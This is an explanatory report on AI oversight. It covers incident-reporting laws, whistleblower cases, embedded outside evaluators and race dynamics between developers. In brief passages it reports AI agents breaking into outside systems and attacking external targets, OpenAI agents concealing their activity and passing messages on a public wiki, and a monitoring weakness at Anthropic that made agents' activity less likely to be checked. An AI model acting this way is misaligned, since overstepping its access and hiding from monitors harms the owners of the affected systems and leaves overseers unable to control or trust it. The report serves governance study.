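Developers had a private channel before these incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The arrangement resembles the information-sharing centres in cybersecurity, and confidentiality lets members speak more freely. But outsiders can't check whether members received a warning or acted on it. For example, Google may have told its rivals about Gemini's break-ins long before it told the public.

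Anyone can search public incident databases, but they rely mostly on information that has already been published. Volunteers and researchers build the AI Incident Database largely from news reports. It has an entry on an OpenAI agent that entered nonpublic areas of an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and it also covers a consultancy's report to the Australian government that contained invented references. A hospital or a journalist can therefore look up both ordinary and alarming failures there.

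These databases are much less useful for counting incidents. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has two entries for what seems to be the same Meta break-in. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count this break-in twice, and would have missed Google's until September.

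### What the law requires

Four laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a government, and as of early December 2026 two of them are in force.

| Law | In force? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
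| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Up to 15 days |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will do the same, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. Nolan reports that the EU allows two days for the most severe incidents. The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay". The two-day deadline comes from a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025.

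A short deadline matters only if the law counts the event as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Two involve death or bodily injury, and the third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody physically. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

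The law's fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing, so this category could arguably apply. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any existing duty to report.

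Late amendments to California's law narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which excluded some near misses, according to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it after the summer's break-ins, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Commission received at least one report under European law that the public had not seen. It confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. It is therefore unclear whether the legal duty led OpenAI to warn the Commission early or to file a report after the news broke.

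Reports to governments don't necessarily reach anyone else. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary with identifying details removed, but there are so few frontier developers that it will have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous. Federal arrangements are even less visible. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

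These laws do little about present harms. None of the three state laws would treat discrimination by a hiring tool as a critical safety incident. The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems could cover such discrimination, but it can't have much effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could reveal a rise in distress among users, but not which conversations made it worse.

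### When employees speak up

Employees may be the only people who know about a danger their company hasn't disclosed. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, who may see the same failures. Illinois's law will add its own whistleblower protections in January.

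On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

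The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before. Colleagues who don't know these things may still decide it is safer to say less.

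California's whistleblower protection might not have helped with conversations like these, because it covers reports made to public authorities or within the company, not to outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who works with outside evaluators depends largely on the developer's rules about what the evaluators may be told.

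## How independent are the outside evaluators?

An evaluator from outside a company is not automatically independent of it. The company may have chosen the evaluator, may be paying, or may be able to stop the results from coming out. Five questions cover most of the ways a developer can influence an evaluation:

- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- What access does the evaluator get?
- Who controls publication?
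- What happens after a bad finding?

The answers depend largely on the form of evaluation. In an uninvited audit, researchers test a product without asking its maker. In a contracted evaluation, the developer arranges for an outside organisation to test a model, usually before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, and government testers work for a state. The table gives typical answers for each form.

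| | Uninvited audit | Contracted evaluation | Embedded evaluation | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The evaluators themselves | The developer | The developer | The government, though the developer may be free to refuse |
| Who pays? | Usually a university, charity or newspaper | Usually the developer | The evaluator's donors, the developer, or both | Taxpayers |
| What access? | Whatever a customer gets | Often an unreleased model, for a limited time | Internal systems, documents and staff, within agreed limits | Often an unreleased model, if the developer cooperates |
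| Who controls publication? | The evaluators | Depends on the contract | The evaluators, subject to redactions | The government |
| What follows a bad finding? | The developer may fix the fault, ignore it or threaten to sue | The developer decides, and can hire someone else next time | Managers hear about it, and perhaps the board | Officials can press for changes, but may be unable to require them |

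Outside researchers usually have only the access a customer has unless the developer grants them more, so the evaluators with the most access depend on the company they are evaluating. Much of the debate about independent evaluation concerns how to give evaluators that access without making them dependent on the developer.

### Audits nobody asked for

The best-known uninvited audit of AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%. No product was wrong more than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong in more than a third of cases for darker-skinned women.

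The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The second audit also included Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
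|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show whether they had improved. But their error rates in 2018 were about the same as those of the three named companies a year earlier. If general progress in the technology had fixed the problem, it should have helped Amazon too. Public embarrassment is the more likely explanation for the named companies' improvement, and its effect seems to have been mostly limited to them.

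The audits had limits. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a particular person, and neither audit measured how often police software picks out the wrong suspect. Companies may also have improved most on the kind of photograph they knew the auditors would use. Even a face-scanning product that works equally well on everybody is still a surveillance tool, and some critics don't want such products sold at all.

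Outsiders can still find things this way. In 2026, outside researchers noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on a German wiki. They could do so because the agents had left traces on a public website, but no customer could have discovered what the same agents were doing on OpenAI's own servers.

### Legal safe harbours

Researchers who test a chatbot without the company's invitation can get into trouble. Testing whether it will help with a crime requires asking it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account, which may end the study. It might also sue, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. A graduate student may be unable to afford to fight even a weak lawsuit.

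*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A technical safe harbour would commit them not to suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. Universities or other third parties could vet applicants, to screen out criminals who claim to be doing research without letting developers choose their own critics.

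In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women may not count as security research. Developers can voluntarily promise researchers protection, but legislation would be more reliable because developers can usually rewrite their own terms. Any safe harbour protects researchers who test what they can already access, but doesn't expand that access.

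### Evaluators who need an invitation

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Contracted evaluators get that access, and their results can be unflattering. Gray Swan estimated that attacks on Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's own tests had indicated, and OpenAI published that estimate. But a reader of a system card can't tell whether the company commissioned other tests and left them out. An evaluator who hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient.

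Governments are starting to require outside evaluation without changing who chooses the evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, according to the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The developer will therefore still pick its auditor, as companies generally do with financial auditors.

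Charnock and colleagues point out that most contracted evaluators have tested models through an external connection, without seeing the systems around them. These tests don't cover the dangers of internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

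The first attempt at a deeper evaluation took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. One made some of the agents' activity much less likely to be checked, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's own staff had missed it despite having that knowledge, and an uninvited auditor would have had almost no chance of finding it.

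METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. So the two best examples of embedded evaluation produced useful findings with very few people and very little time, but they don't show what such evaluators would find if they stayed on.

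### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

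These were short public statements, and "employee-like" can mean a great deal or rather little. A week later the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) tried to pin the idea down. The Forum is a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, and its open letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
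- **Variety.** Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and restricted to interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
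- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter drew support from people who disagree about much else. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, Daniel Kokotajlo of "AI 2027" and Arvind Narayanan of "AI as Normal Technology". They also include the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work and influence if developers agree. Some people in companies and governments signed the October letter, *Trust Needs Evidence*, so the general idea has supporters among the people it would affect.

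### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published its own preferences for outside safety assessments on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas for review and seven principles. One area is the company's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports these arguments and whether its teams kept to the conditions they set. OpenAI's document also gives developers time to fix problems before publication and lets them request redactions.

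On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. They have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring as well.
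- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The work is probably useful, but helping a company improve its training is different from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

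GovAI's paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommends answers to most of them. The table compares those recommendations with the agreement terms that Transluce and Apollo have disclosed.

| Design question | What GovAI recommends | What the OpenAI pilots provide |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | Transluce: internal alignment tests. Apollo: subversion during training, testing and internal use |
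| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees doing similar work | Selected models, data and documents. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents | During the pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
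| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report from Transluce and two from Apollo, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government | Transluce can go to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

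Some of these terms are good. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, so it doesn't lose a fee if the results are bad. The safety committee will get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least learn if OpenAI blocks something important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

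Other terms are harder to defend. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but is not allowed to publish any results about it. The public can already test released models, so access to internal ones is a large part of the reason for having embedded evaluators.

Letting developers decide whether a report is published can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. GovAI's paper mentions, as one way to ease developers' fears, a contract that lets them withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Suppose evaluators find serious problems at four of ten developers, and three of those four withdraw. The public would see seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems, so these problems would appear to affect 14% of developers instead of 40%.

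### "Employee-like" access

Researchers quickly complained that the November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have a very narrow scope, only two of the four really seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list.

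Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But suppose an engineer mentions that one of the monitors has been switched off for a month. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't get the records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may also be more guarded with assessors since OpenAI's October dismissals.

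OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All of this may be true without the access meeting the promise. Transluce, which has read the contract, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

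Mowshowitz considers the pilots valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he also sees them as a retreat. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary industry pledges, and did not mention Altman's commitments. The fuller assessment that Transluce expects in 2027 will better show whether OpenAI was starting small or scaling down.

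### Money and careers

An evaluator with full access to a company's systems can still be too close to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members are. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluation organisations. Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has put a great deal into reducing long-term risk. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluation organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, one of the movement's funders.

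Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity partly funded by oil money paid for the inspectors. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many would. The expected replies are that some of the billionaires have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answers that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend, and that oversight also needs public trust.

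People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 says that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman read it and published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a list of loopholes:

- It asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are hoping for a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
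- It bars control by the company under evaluation, but not expressly by a rival of that company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The standard would require disclosure of a stake Anthropic still held, but would not forbid the arrangement for that reason.
- It can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

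Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The standard could cover the previous four years instead of the present day. GovAI's paper notes that US law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking a job with a bank within a year of examining it, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also include cooling-off periods.

But the loopholes aren't evidence that anyone has skewed a result. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed in its own report. METR also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and contradicted OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator serving the labs' interests would not be expected to do either. However, outsiders can't see what an evaluator decided to leave out.

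Research in medicine gives some reason to worry that funding could bias evaluators. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them. The comparison with AI evaluators is loose, because many of the evaluators' donors believe AI is dangerous. Some of those donors have also invested in AI companies, so it isn't clear whether any bias would make a model look safer or more dangerous.

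The donors' interests could also influence what evaluators look for. All four of OpenAI's November assessments concern alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models, and none concerns discrimination. Transluce has separately evaluated how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems, so evaluators in this circle don't ignore present harms. But a developer could give its embedded evaluators everything they ask for without any of them asking how its model treats job applicants. The Forum's second condition would help if "differing viewpoints" includes people from outside the Forum's circle.

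### Taking the choice away from the developer

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to please it, and one funded by donors will face questions about those donors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers that opted in, which would pay fees to support the system. An auditor that wrote a harsh report would not have to rely on the same company for its next job.

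The memo compares this with crash tests, aircraft certification and the auditing of public companies. There is also direct evidence from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

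The result is encouraging, but the researchers changed several things together, so it isn't clear how much the random assignment contributed. Measurements are also easier to repeat at a chimney than in an AI laboratory, where two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive and no standard instrument will settle it. Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and GovAI's paper describes the number of organisations qualified for embedded work as relatively small, so a random draw might pick from the same few the developer would have chosen anyway.

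The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan because developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, unless customers, insurers or governments start to insist on an accredited audit. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. That is partly why it recommends that private auditors do the testing, but a White House that pressured the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors got accreditation and where they went.

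### Government testers

The United States already has a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

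In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as an independent division of the department. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

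None of these reports says that the White House changed a test result, and governments are entitled to coordinate their own staff. But the administration wants American AI companies to succeed, and a tester who answers to it may find it awkward to report that a leading American model is dangerous. Outsiders currently have little information with which to check for this, but they could do so if the centre published its methods and results.

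The same administration also sought to delay the UK AI Security Institute's access to new models. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Koopman (2026) reported in City AM, in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, that the US Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with allies. Anthropic said that access was initially limited to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen it.

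The administration reversed its ban within weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Daily Telegraph report that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister lobbied for it. The institute had built its access on good relations with the developers, which weren't enough to protect that access when another government objected. Testing American systems first is not unreasonable, though, if the wait is short.

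OpenAI let the institute test Astra before its release at the start of September. In the institute's tests, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, which it had never done in OpenAI's own bait test. If OpenAI had withheld Astra from the institute, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, customers would have started using the model with only OpenAI's more reassuring result available.

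## Why do developers race, and what could restrain them?

Letting outsiders test a model takes time, and a developer that waits for them may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Most precautions put a developer at a similar disadvantage, which helps explain why companies can rush even when they would all prefer to be careful.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to finish similar models. Each can either be careful, by testing properly and fixing the problems it finds, or rush. The table shows what each gains, in arbitrary units, with A's gain first.

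| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

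Now suppose rushing costs a developer 1.5, because courts make it pay for the harm it causes or a regulator fines it. If its rival is careful, rushing now brings 2.5, while care brings 3. If its rival rushes, rushing brings 0.5, while care brings 1. Each developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both get 3, and neither pays the charge.

Any charge above 1 would deter rushing, as long as the developer expects to pay it. If a rushing developer gets caught only half the time, a fine of 1.5 costs it 0.75 on average, and it still gains by rushing. The fine would have to exceed 2. Independent evaluation and incident reporting make it harder to rush unnoticed, so they can restrain a race even if they never fix a fault directly.

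Among other things, the game leaves out that real developers meet repeatedly, so each can promise to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush from then on. A developer that breaks this truce gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. If there is always an even chance of another round, breaking the truce is worth 6 on average, the same as keeping it and getting 3 every round. If another round is more likely than that, the truce can hold without a fine. It breaks down if a developer thinks the next model will settle the contest for good.

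The table also includes only the developers' gains, so it omits harm to others, such as a job applicant whom a rushed hiring tool wrongly rejects. And a careful product may sell better, in which case the developers face no dilemma.

### The danger of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first transformative AI. Their model has four variables:

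- *n*, the number of teams.
- *s*, the safety precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *μ*, the importance of skill. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, cutting corners gains a team little by comparison.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The researchers looked for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own precautions.

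If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = lead/*e*, again up to 1, where the lead is over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks.

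The table applies the paper's formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Teams | Enmity | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

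Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners. Once teams know their own capability, also knowing everyone else's can make them safer, as it does in the last row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low. More teams usually add to the danger, and less enmity always reduces it.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a decisive prize, which people who doubt long-term risk tend to dispute. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, which gives them all some reason to hold back. A discriminatory product mostly hurts people outside the industry, so its maker has even less reason to be careful.

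The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, meaning how close each team is to winning, so the result is not an argument against sharing safety information. Rivals learn little about a developer's capability from a report that its chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. Publishing a working safeguard may even reduce the pressure on rivals, since they can then be careful without spending as long on it. The paper itself suggests sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and warns that secrecy can hinder trust.

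Test results are harder to classify, because a score on a hacking test shows both how dangerous a model is and how far ahead its developer is. A developer could share such scores with a regulator or an evaluator first, while sending descriptions of flaws and fixes to its rivals immediately. But developers already advertise their benchmark scores, so keeping a few safety results secret would do little to hide who is ahead.

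### Why companies spend too little on safety

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Many of the people harmed aren't customers. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial mainly harms the defendants, not the court that pays for it. Some harms are too diffuse to blame on one company, or too large for any company to pay for. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country.

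Drug companies also benefit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. This expense corresponds to the penalty for rushing in the two-developer game.

Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they accept that it may not. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If companies can do well without being first, they have less reason to race.

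They also list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate. Four of them correspond to changing a number in the game.

| Condition | What it means in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the other to be careful |
| Shared upside | Both gain more than 3 when both are careful |
| Low exposure | A careful developer gets more than 1 when its rival rushes |
| Low advantage | A developer that rushes alone gets less than 4 |
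| Shared downside | Both get less than 2 when both rush |

Trust alone doesn't help in the original game, since rushing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to be careful. If bad publicity cuts the reward for rushing alone from 4 to 2.5, being careful becomes the best reply to a careful rival, though rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes. Trust then matters, because a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

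This explains why Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, as well as joint research, outside oversight and rewards for meeting standards. They stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to behave that way. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had an interest in a more favourable view of AI companies, but some employees do press their own managers for more caution.

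### What competition has already cost

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and that some felt pressured to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with a new OpenAI model now sometimes had days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to more efficient, partly automated methods. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but automation does little to catch faults that appear only after weeks of use or that nobody has thought to measure.

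Competition has weakened developers' safety promises as well as their tests. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that unconditional promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By June, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

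Other safety frameworks have had similar conditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

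The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible for some dangers, but it doesn't work for harms to a company's own customers. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, one company's safeguard may prevent very little. A public threat to relax safeguards could even discourage rivals from relaxing theirs first, as in the repeated game. But when a distressed teenager talks to ChatGPT, the existence of a rival chatbot with weaker safeguards doesn't make ChatGPT's safeguards any less useful.

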